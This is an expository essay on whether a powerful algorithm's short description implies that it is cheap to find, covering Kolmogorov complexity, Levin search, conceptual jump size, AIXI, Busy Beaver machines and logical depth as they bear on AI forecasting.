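# Does a Short Description Make a Powerful Algorithm Easy to Find? Program Length, Running Time and Search Cost in AI Forecasting

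## What is the question, and what are its terms?

AI forecasters often argue that if a few pages of code would be enough for some powerful algorithm, researchers or the training of a neural network will soon find it. This argument infers how hard a program is to find from how long it is. There are far fewer short programs than long ones, so a searcher who starts with the short ones has fewer to try, but there are still more programs of 300 bits than anyone could ever try. Whether the inference holds depends on who is looking, what they already know, how they test a candidate, and how many different programs would pass the test.

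### Turing's estimate

Alan Turing made one of the earliest forecasts of this kind in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He described an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and asked how large a program the machine would need to play it well. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. Turing inclined to the low end and thought that most of this storage held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than $10^9$ digits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he concluded that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". If they worked every day of the year, they would produce 60 × 1,000 ×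 365 × 50, or about 1.1 billion digits.

Turing's estimate leaves out most of the difficulty because it assumes that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. Sixty people writing at his pace are enough to write down a program they already know how to write. The estimate doesn't count code that fails, designs that a test rules out, or years spent on an approach that leads nowhere. These are all part of the *search cost*, which is the total computation, including failed attempts and testing, that a given searcher spends before it finds a program that meets a given test.

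Turing knew that it did, and in his next sentence he asked for a faster method. He suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, hoping that a child's brain has so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. This is already an argument from short description. Even so, he didn't expect the first attempt to produce a good child machine. He compared the trials to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped they would go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a random mutation to fix it.

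Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. The first evidence of a machine passing a standard three-party test came after seventy-five. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When told to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56%. Discarded work may not explain the whole delay, since Turing may also have underestimated the program's length. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which even at one bit each is some four hundred times his estimate, though nobody has shown that the game needs so many. A training process found these numbers, so no team of sixty had to type them in.

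### Length, running time and search cost

A combination lock illustrates how program length, running time and search cost differ. The code of a lock with four wheels is only four decimal digits long, or about 13 bits, and anyone who knows it can open the lock in seconds. But a thief who knows nothing about the code and takes five seconds over each attempt may need fourteen hours to find it. With eight wheels, the code is twice as long and the owner needs a few more seconds to enter it, but the thief may need sixteen years.

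Small changes to the story change the search cost without changing the length of the code. If the lock opens to any of a hundred codes, the thief's work falls about a hundredfold. Those hundred codes are the *target set*, all the candidates that would pass the test. If the thief can feel each wheel catch at the right digit, forty attempts are enough, and eight wheels need only eighty. Such partial feedback can matter more than length. If the lock has a timer, so that even the right code takes an hour to work, the thief must spend an hour on every guess. Running time adds to search cost in the same way, because a searcher usually has to run a program to test it. Levin search, a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time, combines program length and running time in a single bound.

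Programs are like codes in this respect. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. The program was short and fast, but anyone other than Turing would have had to work it out from its replies.

Program length, running time and search cost are all known for one very small program. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The Busy Beaver contest asks which machine with a given number of internal states runs longest on a blank tape before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the case of five states and two symbols. There are 16,679,880,978,201 such machines,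 so 44 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The winner runs for 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can easily carry out. A 1983 competition in Dortmund produced a machine that ran for 134,467 steps, and Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the eventual winner in 1989.

Nobody yet knew whether it was the longest-running machine. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that no one would ever prove it. The proof came in 2024, after an online collaboration had skipped the redundant machines, worked through the remaining 181,385,789, and written individual arguments for 13 that no general method could settle. The search for this 44-bit program therefore took six years from Dortmund if the test was to find the machine that holds the record today, and forty-one if the test was also to prove that it runs the longest.

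### Kolmogorov complexity

*Description length* is the number of bits that it takes to write a program or object down in a stated language. It depends on the skill of whoever does the writing. Kolmogorov complexity takes the writer out of it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the mid-1960s. Fix a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program at all. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

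$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

The program can run for any length of time. Most current work also requires it to mark its own end, which adds at most on the order of $\log n$ bits to the complexity of an $n$-bit string. A string of a million zeros has a tiny complexity, because a loop and the number one million will produce it. Such strings are rare. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-2}$ programs shorter than $n-2$ bits, so more than three-quarters of $n$-bit strings have no program that saves more than two bits, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows.

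*Conditional complexity*, $K(x|y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ given $y$ as input. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, takes a table of random digits and makes a second table from the last digit of each one's square. The second table has no short description by itself, but a one-line rule produces it from the first. Recovering the first table from the second takes a longer program, because 3 and 7 both become 9, and the program would need an extra bit to specify which digit it was. Conditional complexity is usually the relevant measure for forecasting, because researchers start from a literature, a programming language and a set of working systems, and a new algorithm may be only a small addition to those.

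Both definitions seem to hang on the choice of $U$, since the same program can be shorter in Python than in LISP. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. To run programs for some other universal computer $V$ on $U$, put an emulator of $V$ in front of them. The emulator has the same length whatever $x$ is, and the argument works equally well in the other direction, so there is a constant $c$, which depends on $U$ and $V$ alone, such that for every string $x$

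$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

Kolmogorov expected the constant to be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for reasonable languages. That is negligible compared with the length of *War and Peace*, but it can be as large as a short program itself. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to alter a universal computer so that one very short program makes it run any long program you choose. The altered computer is still universal and the theorem still holds, but the output of the long program now has a complexity of only a few bits. *LT^2C^2* (2013) likewise notes that for any given sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity. The long program is now built into the language, so whoever designed the language must already have had it.

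So the claim that an algorithm has a short description means little until someone names the language. A constant number of extra bits that matters little when measuring length may also make a search infeasible. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates for a searcher who tries programs blindly, so 300 additional bits multiply it by about $10^{90}$.

No program can compute $K$ for every string. Suppose one could, and that it was a million characters long (the numbers come from Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe*). With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity of two million, and then print that string. The whole program would be barely longer than a million characters, yet it would print something that supposedly needs two million, so no such program can exist. The argument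 resembles Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number that cannot be described in 20 words or less", a phrase which seems to describe that number in twelve. In practice, the difficulty is that some programs never halt. Showing that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell a slow program from one that will run forever. Even among the five-state machines, Blanchard and colleagues report one that settles into its endless loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps.

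Any program that prints $x$ gives an upper bound on $K(x)$, because $K(x)$ can be no greater than that program's length. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Scientific American, suggests file compressors such as gzip as a crude approximation. The online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) denies that gzip can approximate $K$. The notebook is right that gzip guarantees no close estimate, because a compressed file gives only an upper bound and there is no general way to tell how far below it the true value lies. For example, gzip finds no pattern in the digits of pi, although a short program can print them. Similarly, finding a short algorithm for a task proves that one exists, but there is no general procedure for establishing this beforehand.

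Kolmogorov acknowledged as a defect that his measure ignores what the English translation calls the "difficulty" of preparing a program. In the sentences that follow, he discusses running time rather than the work of finding a program. He notes that some objects have very short programs that would finish only after an absurdly long computation. Logical depth, the time that a shortest or nearly shortest program needs to produce its object, is one later attempt to measure what he had left out. Kolmogorov's definition also leaves out the work of finding the program.

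### What counts as a powerful algorithm

Sometimes "powerful algorithm" means a method for a hard problem, such as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of the variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model discovered, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, links to two follow-up proofs intended to be simple.

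This kind of power concerns inputs of unlimited size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the version with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. A forecast of "a powerful algorithm for 3-SAT" would therefore have come true in theory, but the algorithm would not have helped anyone solve a formula in practice.

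The phrase may also mean a learning architecture, a design that becomes capable through training. These can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind today's chatbots, in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. "Everything else is just efficiency," he writes. The 200 lines don't include the Python interpreter, which is a much longer program, and "efficiency" covers much of what separates this script from a useful system. Karpathy describes the script as the end of several projects and a decade of trying to simplify such models.

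The algorithm may also be one that training produces inside a network, and then its length is harder to define. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself, started from the rules and a learning procedure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both are simple to describe, yet the trained network is large and plays at a superhuman level. By Kolmogorov's definition the network has a short description too, because a program that contains the recipe and the random choices (or a short seed for them) can print it. But that program has to repeat all of the training. $K$ ignores this computation because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which is why Finzi and colleagues object to it.

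### The two forecasts

Two arguments in AI forecasting rely on short descriptions. The first is that a far better method for learning, or for some hard problem, could probably fit on a few pages, so researchers, human or artificial, will find it before long, perhaps suddenly and without much computing power. The second is that an algorithm that searches over options by some internal criterion is a compact way to do well at many tasks, so gradient descent will tend to produce one. Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its error. A search algorithm learned this way is called an *inner optimizer*, or mesa-optimizer.

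These forecasts depend on different assumptions. Researchers can read one another's papers and reason about why an attempt failed, and a single success is enough because everyone else can copy it. Gradient descent involves no such reading or reasoning, but it has a signal at every step about which small change would help. It also stops at whatever scores well, whether or not that is an optimizer. So training could miss a short inner optimizer, even if one exists, if a longer program that passes the same test is closer to the initial weights.

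## When does a short program mean a cheap search?

A program's length predicts how hard it is to find when the searcher can recognize a solution but has no idea where to look. Such a searcher can only try programs at random or in a fixed order, so the length of the shortest program that works determines the number of attempts to within a constant factor.

### Drawing programs at random

Take a universal computer $U$ whose programs mark their own end, and feed it coin flips, heads for 1 and tails for 0, until it has read a whole program. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, because every one of its bits has to come out right. Several programs may print the same string $x$, so the probability that $U$ prints $x$ is the sum

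$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The shortest program contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ by itself, so $m(x)$ is at least that large. It might be far larger if an enormous number of longer programs also print $x$. Leonid Levin's *coding theorem* of 1974 excludes this. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, state it as

$$-\log_2 m(x) = K(x) + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an error that stays below some constant for every $x$.

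The proof turns many long programs into one short one. It runs all programs in parallel and, for each string, keeps a running total of the probability of the programs that have printed it so far. Whenever a string's total reaches a new power of two, $2^{-k}$, the string gets a new codeword of $k+1$ bits. Each such codeword uses up $2^{-(k+1)}$ of the available codes, so all the codewords for $x$ together use up no more than $m(x)$. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so there is room for every codeword without any of them being the beginning of another. A fixed program can repeat this process to translate a codeword back into its string. The last codeword for $x$ has at most about $\log_2(1/m(x)) + 2$ bits, so $x$ has a program of at most about that length plus the length of the translator. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) concludes that a string with many long descriptions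 must also have a short one.

Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, imagines Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff comparing strings. Kolmogorov has found a 100-bit program for his string. Solomonoff has found $2^{50}$ programs for his, each 110 bits long, and points out that their combined probability is $2^{-60}$, which makes his string much more likely than Kolmogorov's. By the coding theorem, Solomonoff's string must also have a program of about 60 bits plus a constant, which he hasn't found yet.

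So a searcher who draws programs at random needs about $2^{K(x)}$ draws to produce $x$. That is about a million draws if $K(x)$ is 20 bits and $10^{30}$ if it is 100. But the searcher can't run each program to its end before drawing the next, because some never halt. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) shows that even if an oracle removed those programs, the average running time of the rest would be infinite. The searcher therefore has to limit how long each program runs, as well as the number of draws.

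### Levin search

Levin found a way to do this in 1973. He recalls being excited by Kolmogorov's use of a universal computer to define complexity, and noticing that a similar construction gives an algorithm, optimal up to a constant factor, for any search problem. A search problem here is one with a test for candidate answers, such as finding the factors of a number, which can be checked by multiplying them.

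Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a simple version. The search starts with a small time budget $T$ and runs each program for at most $T \cdot 2^{-\ell}$ steps, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. This limit includes the time to test the program's answer. If no program passes, the search doubles $T$ and starts again.

The shares add up to no more than $T$, so a round never costs more than its budget. A program that needs $t$ steps succeeds once $T$ reaches $t \cdot 2^{\ell}$. Since $T$ doubles each time, the successful round has a budget of less than $2t \cdot 2^{\ell}$, and all the earlier rounds together cost less than that one. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

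$$4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$$

steps, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another. (Solomonoff has a 2 in place of the 4.) Suppose $t$ is 1,000 and a supercomputer performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. Finding a 60-bit program takes at most 77 minutes. For a 100-bit program the limit is 160 million years.

Computer scientists call the method optimal because the factor $2^{\ell}$ depends on the program and doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If some 1,000-bit program factors large numbers quickly, then Levin search, which is easy to write, also factors them but takes about $10^{301}$ times as long. Luca Trevisan studies whether this exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial in a 2010 paper on what he called the program-enumeration bottleneck, listed in ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*.

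Hutter (2000), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed the large factor by another route. His algorithm starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly. It then goes through all possible proofs, looking for one which establishes that some other program computes the same function within a stated time. It spends part of its time on the proofs and part on running the best program they have turned up so far. If $p$ is a program with such a proof and $t_p(x)$ is its proven time limit on input $x$, the algorithm needs at most

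$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute the limit itself, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are constants that don't depend on $x$. On large enough inputs it is only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct.

The time spent searching is now in $c_p$, which has to cover the enumeration of proofs up to the right one. There are about $10^{150}$ possible proofs of 500 bits, and 500 bits is the length of one line of text. Hutter's algorithm is no use in practice, but it's a warning to anyone who reasons from short descriptions. Hutter shows that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it. You can get a short and nearly optimal program by writing down a slow one and attaching his fixed procedure. This takes no discovery, because the program does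 all the searching when it runs.

### Does time count for anything beside length?

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, conclude that $K$ is not an adequate foundation for a theory of learning with limited computation, because it ignores running time. Levin proposed a measure that does count time. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as

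$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\{|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U(p) \text{ prints } x \text{ in at most } t \text{ steps}\}$$

This is the logarithm of the Levin search bound, without its constant. Levin search takes about $2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps to find a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 t$.

Vanessa Kosoy has conjectured that any program for general intelligence has a large $Kt$. A commenter replied that the logarithm in $Kt$ makes running time negligible. He calculated that spending $2^{100}$ years on a huge 3-SAT formula adds only about 160 bits, while the formula itself takes up several kilobytes. He suggested adding the running time itself to the program length, instead of its logarithm.

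The commenter's arithmetic is right, but each bit of running time doubles the work of a search, just as each bit of program length does, and 160 of them multiply it by $10^{48}$. The kilobytes would matter only to a searcher who had to guess the formula. A solver gets the formula as input, so the total for its solution is the length of a short solver plus the 160 bits, nearly all of it time. Lu and Oliveira give an example with almost no input. The fastest method they know for constructing an $n$-bit prime without randomness takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps. For a 1,000-bit prime, the program needs some fixed code and about 10 bits to state the number 1,000, whereas the running time contributes about 500 bits.

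Adding plain running time would also misjudge how much work a search takes. A 100-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps would score 1,100, and a 200-bit program with the same running time would score 1,200, although a blind searcher needs $10^{30}$ times as much work to find the longer one. The objection does hold for large programs that run in ordinary amounts of time. If a program takes up a megabyte and runs for a day on a laptop, the logarithm of its running time adds fewer than 50 bits to its length of eight million bits, but no one could find a program that long by blind search.

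The same commenter's better point was that a program meant to find an AI could put off the search by immediately printing an "AI" whose first act is to carry it out. The $Kt$ of an AI would then be hardly more than its $K$. Kosoy answered that her measure of intelligence takes computing time into account, so this AI would not count as intelligent. Hutter's algorithm needs the same answer. Unless the test limits running time, a short program can pass it by leaving all the work for later.

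### Searchers who are not blind

Levin's bound is an upper limit on search time, and a searcher with any guidance may do far better. A program's length alone doesn't determine how many yes-or-no answers a searcher needs to find it. Each answer supplies at most one bit of information, so picking out one program from $2^{100}$ equally likely ones takes about 100 answers if each rules out half of the remaining candidates, and up to about $10^{30}$ if each rules out only one.

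A searcher may also start with better guesses. Achille and Soatto replace $2^{-\ell}$ in Levin's bound with the probability $m(A)$ that the searcher gives to a program $A$, so the bound on search time becomes a constant times $t/m(A)$. For a language model that reasons step by step, they divide the number of steps in a successful chain of reasoning by the probability that the model produces that chain. If a solution takes 1,000 steps and the model would write it once in a million tries, the search takes about $10^9$ steps. Blind guessing doesn't lower this number. A machine that has to find an $n$-bit key could guess the first $k$ bits and try all possibilities for the others. It would then finish in $2^{n-k}$ steps but succeed only once in $2^k$ attempts, so dividing the steps by the probability still gives $2^n$. Neural networks also favor some solutions over others, but whether their simplicity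 bias leads them to short programs is a separate question.

Good guesses have to come from somewhere. Suppose a computable procedure $D$ produces $x$ with probability $p$. By a lemma in *The Equivalence of Sampling and Searching* (2010),

$$K(x) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + K(D) + O(1)$$

If $x$ has a complexity of 1,000 bits and $D$ produces it once in a million draws, those odds account for about 20 bits, so $D$ itself must contain at least about 980 bits, up to the constant. A simple searcher can therefore find a complex program in few draws only if it gets information from outside, through data, feedback or a designer who knew something about the answer. The same inequality holds for conditional complexity, so anything already in the literature counts as outside information.

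### Any program that passes will do

The difficulty of a random search depends on the probability that an attempt lands anywhere in the target set. For example, if a test accepts any million-bit string that gzip cannot shorten, almost every sequence of a million coin flips passes. The search ends after one or two attempts, even though the string it finds will almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. Judging the difficulty by the length of that string would overestimate the number of attempts by a factor of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

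Achille and Soatto give a formula for this. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that an attempt reaches some acceptable answer within $t$ steps. A searcher who gives up after $t$ steps and starts afresh will need $1/F(t)$ attempts on average, so the expected cost is

$$\frac{t}{F(t)}$$

and the best cutoff is the one that makes this smallest. If one attempt in a million succeeds within 1,000 steps but one in a thousand succeeds within 10,000, the longer attempts are a hundred times cheaper overall. The searcher needn't know the best cutoff in advance, because a standard schedule of restarts costs only a logarithmic factor more.

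Length regains some importance here. The digits of pi also pass the gzip test, even though a short program generates them. Suppose the shortest known program for some task has 100 bits, but $2^{80}$ programs of 150 bits would also work. Their combined probability is $2^{-70}$, about a billion times that of the 100-bit program. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) proves that such a set must also have a member with a description of about 70 bits, apart from logarithmic terms and constants.

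The reason is roughly that if a set has a thousandth of the total probability, a few thousand random draws will almost surely include one of its members. A short program can generate a suitable list of draws, and a dozen bits are enough to specify the member's position on the list. A set could avoid every such list only if it contained a great deal of information about which programs halt. Epstein and Levin call such sets exotic and argue that they cannot be generated.

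With no limit on running time, the length of the shortest program that passes is a good guide to how hard blind search will be. But a forecaster usually knows only the length of some program that passes, which may be far from the shortest. That shortest program may also be too slow to use. Epstein and Levin warn that time-limited versions of such results are often not straightforward, because some functions are hard to invert. Lu and Oliveira report that even the coding theorem is known for $Kt$ only under an unproved assumption. A version has been proved for programs that may flip coins and need only print $x$ two times out of three, but it allows the description to be twice as long as expected from the probability. It is therefore safer to estimate how often a searcher's proposals would pass than how short a successful program could be.

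### Conceptual jump size

Candidates also differ in how long they take to test. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a gambling house where every bet has the same prize, but bet $i$ costs $d_i$ dollars and wins with probability $p_i$. To minimize expected spending before winning, the gambler should take the bets in order of $p_i/d_i$, from highest to lowest. With two bets, starting with bet 1 costs $d_1 + (1-p_1)d_2$ on average and starting with bet 2 costs $d_2 + (1-p_2)d_1$, so bet 1 should come first exactly when $p_1/d_1$ is larger than $p_2/d_2$. In a search, $d_i$ is the time it takes to generate and test a candidate. An idea with a 1% chance of working that takes a week to test should therefore wait until after one with a 0.1% chance that takes an hour.

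Solomonoff gave the name *conceptual jump size* to the ratio

$$\frac{T}{P}$$

where $T$ is the time needed to test a known solution and $P$ is the probability that the searcher assigns to it. He had used it as a rough estimate of search cost before he met Levin, whose procedure showed that a searcher could achieve it. It is an upper bound, because the searcher may come across a different solution first.

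The time each test takes can matter as much as the number of candidates. If checking a short program takes a microsecond, a single processor can search through $2^{40}$ of them in about thirteen days. But testing a new learning method may mean training a network with it. If each test takes an hour on one machine, a thousand machines would need six weeks to test $2^{20}$ candidates and more than a century to test $2^{30}$.

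### How known concepts shorten the next step

Conceptual jump size depends on what the searcher has already learned, because learning changes $P$. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a machine must learn what arithmetic signs mean from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". It writes programs in a language of seven symbols, three for the items on the line and four for the arithmetic operations. At first all the symbols are equally likely, so the program "first item, second item, add" has a probability of $1/7^3$, or 1 in 343. After some examples, the machine learns that successful programs nearly always begin with the first item and the second. The program's probability then rises to about 1 in 4, because only the operation is still uncertain. Once the machine also learns that the sign on the line determines the operation, the correct program is almost certain.

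In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff considers a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of $10^{-16}$. Finding it takes $10^{10}$ seconds, or more than three centuries. If experience with earlier problems lets the machine describe the same solution in half as many bits, its probability rises to $10^{-8}$ and the search takes 100 seconds. He thought halving the description was realistic because a good text compressor had shrunk a file of LISP code more than sixfold. Much of that reduction came from long function names, but he guessed that a factor of two or perhaps three would remain without them.

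The gain is larger when whole procedures become single symbols. Suppose a field has 1,000 known building blocks, such as sorting a list or following a gradient. Naming one takes 10 bits, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, so a new program made of four blocks in a row takes 40 bits, which allows about $10^{12}$ candidates. If each test takes a millisecond, a thousand machines can try them all in less than two weeks. If the searcher doesn't have the blocks, and each takes 100 bits to write out in the basic language, the same program takes 400 bits. The search then has about $10^{120}$ candidates, roughly $10^{108}$ times as many.

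Achille and Soatto generalize this result. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from past data equals the information that the data share with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the search time. They add that the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of whatever produced the data. For example, someone who has studied only simple things has few building blocks to reuse.

An earlier searcher had to find the blocks too. Suppose that a program takes ten inventions, each built on the one before, and that each takes 40 bits to specify given its predecessors. If every invention passes some test of its own, the searcher can find them one at a time, and the attempts add up to about $10^{13}$. But if the intermediate steps are useless and only the finished program passes any test, the searcher has to guess all ten at once, and the attempts multiply to about $10^{120}$. Solomonoff's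 "training sequences" were meant to make the attempts add rather than multiply. They begin with problems that a machine can solve in its basic language, and go on to problems whose solutions are simple combinations of functions it has already learned. He also thought that Newton's laws were much easier to discover from Kepler's than from the raw observations.

A larger library doesn't always help. With a million blocks instead of a thousand, naming one takes 20 bits, so a four-block program takes 80 bits and there are about $10^{24}$ candidates. The searcher also has to learn which blocks suit which problems. Solomonoff planned to do this with a "guiding probability distribution" that would raise the probability of frequently used functions and recognize the contexts where each one applies. He considered it easy to specify in theory but difficult to make fast.

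While a machine is still simple, its trainer can calculate the conceptual jump size of a problem, because he knows a solution and can see the probability the machine assigns to it. Solomonoff expected this to become impossible as the machine learned more. The trainer would then have to treat it like a human student and infer what it had learned from which problems it solved easily. A forecaster can't calculate the jump size for an undiscovered algorithm either, because no solution is known.

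## What does counting running time add?

When running time is unlimited, program length is a poor guide to power, as AIXI shows. Marcus Hutter designed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives each program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) introduces it as a way to build a superintelligent AI with "unlimited computing power and one page of Python code".

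On a real computer, that page of code would never take its first action, because some of the programs it has to consider run forever. According to LessWrong's entry on AIXI, it would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell which programs stop. Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, doesn't need one, because it considers only candidate agents that are at most $\ell$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per action. Candidates must also come with a proof that they never overestimate their reward. For each action, AIXI*tl* runs all the candidates and follows the one that predicts the most reward, which takes about $t \cdot 2^{\ell}$ steps. To match an agent whose program is one kilobyte (8,000 bits) long, AIXI*tl* would need about $10^{2408}$ times as long per action as that agent.

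Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, observe that universal learning algorithms "fit easily in 100 lines of Python". They take this as a sign that AI design has at least some intelligible structure. They add that this brevity doesn't settle whether equally general algorithms could run on realistic hardware, or whether those algorithms would be simple.

A short description is only weak evidence that a powerful algorithm is easy to find, because a short program can leave all the work of solving a task until it runs. If a task has a test that always finishes, a program that tries all strings in order and prints the first that passes is only slightly longer than the test, however hard the task is. Similarly, AIXI has a short description because its goal can be stated briefly.

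### How long can a short program run?

A time limit would rule out such programs, but no formula can turn a program's length into a limit that gives every halting program of that length time to finish. In the Busy Beaver contest, the winner is the $n$-state machine that runs longest before halting, and $S(n)$ is its running time. For one to four states, $S(n)$ is 1, 6, 21 and 107, and for five it is 47,176,870. No program can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$, because we could then find out whether any machine halts by running it for one step more than $S(n)$, and no program can decide that for every machine.

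There are $25^{12}$ six-state machines, so 56 bits are enough to name one, only 12 more than for a five-state machine. Yet Blanchard and colleagues report that the current six-state champion runs for more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 5$ steps. This number is a tower of powers, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, in which the number of twos is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

With hindsight, brute force could have found the five-state champion. Running all 16.7 trillion machines for 47,176,870 steps each takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ steps, or 13 minutes on a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. Blanchard and colleagues built up each machine's table gradually, adding a rule only when the machine first needed it. This left 181,385,789 machines. A single processor performing a billion steps a second could run each of them for 47,176,870 steps in about 99 days total.

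The hard part was proving that the machines still running at that point would never halt. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev released a program of about 6,000 lines and claimed that it settled all but 43 of the five-state machines. The computer-checked proof that one five-state machine never halts is almost 7,000 lines long, although the machine's table has only ten entries.

### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* as a measure of the computation that must have gone into an object. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, give a simple version of his definition. The depth of a string $x$ at significance level $s$ is the running time of the fastest program that prints $x$ and is less than $s$ bits longer than the shortest one:

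$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{t : U(p) \text{ prints } x \text{ in at most } t \text{ steps, and } |p| < K(x) + s\}$$

Suppose that only three programs print a string of about 1,000 bits. One is 100 bits long and runs for $10^{15}$ steps, one is 120 bits long and runs for $10^9$ steps, and one is 1,000 bits long and copies the string out in 1,000 steps. At a significance level of 10 bits, the string's depth is $10^{15}$ steps. At 50 bits, the 120-bit program also qualifies and the depth falls to $10^9$ steps.

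Depth is defined with a significance level because the running time of the shortest program alone is an unreliable measure. A program a few bits longer might be a million times faster, and a slightly different universal computer might make that one the shortest. A blog post, *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), explains that the significance level makes depth stable against such small changes. The level also roughly measures the evidence that an object took a long time to compute. If coin flips had chosen the program, each extra bit would halve its probability, so an object that is still deep at a level of 100 bits is very unlikely to have come from a quick computation.

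A run of zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A string of coin flips is also shallow, because it has no description much shorter than itself and copying it out is fast. A deep string has a short description, but producing the string from that description takes a long time.

*Computational Depth* constructs a deep string by running every program of at most 998 bits for $2^{1000}$ steps and taking the first 1,000-bit string that none of them has printed. Such a string must exist, because there are fewer than $2^{999}$ of these programs. The procedure is itself a short program for the string, but any program that prints it within $2^{1000}$ steps needs at least 999 bits. The string is extremely deep but has no known use, so depth shouldn't be mistaken for value.

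### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result called the *slow growth law*. The proof uses his stricter definition, in which a string is deep at level $s$ if every program that prints it quickly can be compressed by at least $s$ bits.

Let $x$ be shallow, so that some fast program $p$ prints it and cannot be compressed by as much as $s_1$ bits. Choose a second program $q$ by flipping coins, and suppose that it quickly turns $x$ into $y$. Running $p$ and then $q$ prints $y$, and the total time is just the sum of the two. If $y$ is deep at a higher level $s_2$ for that amount of time, the combined program must be compressible by at least $s_2$ bits. Fewer than $s_1$ of these can come from $p$, so the remaining $s_2 - s_1$ have to come from regularities in $q$. Coin flips rarely contain any. By the same kind of counting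 that makes most strings incompressible,

$$\Pr[q \text{ produces such a } y] \le c \cdot 2^{-(s_2 - s_1)}$$

for some constant $c$. Up to that constant, the chance of gaining 40 bits of significance in this way is one in a trillion.

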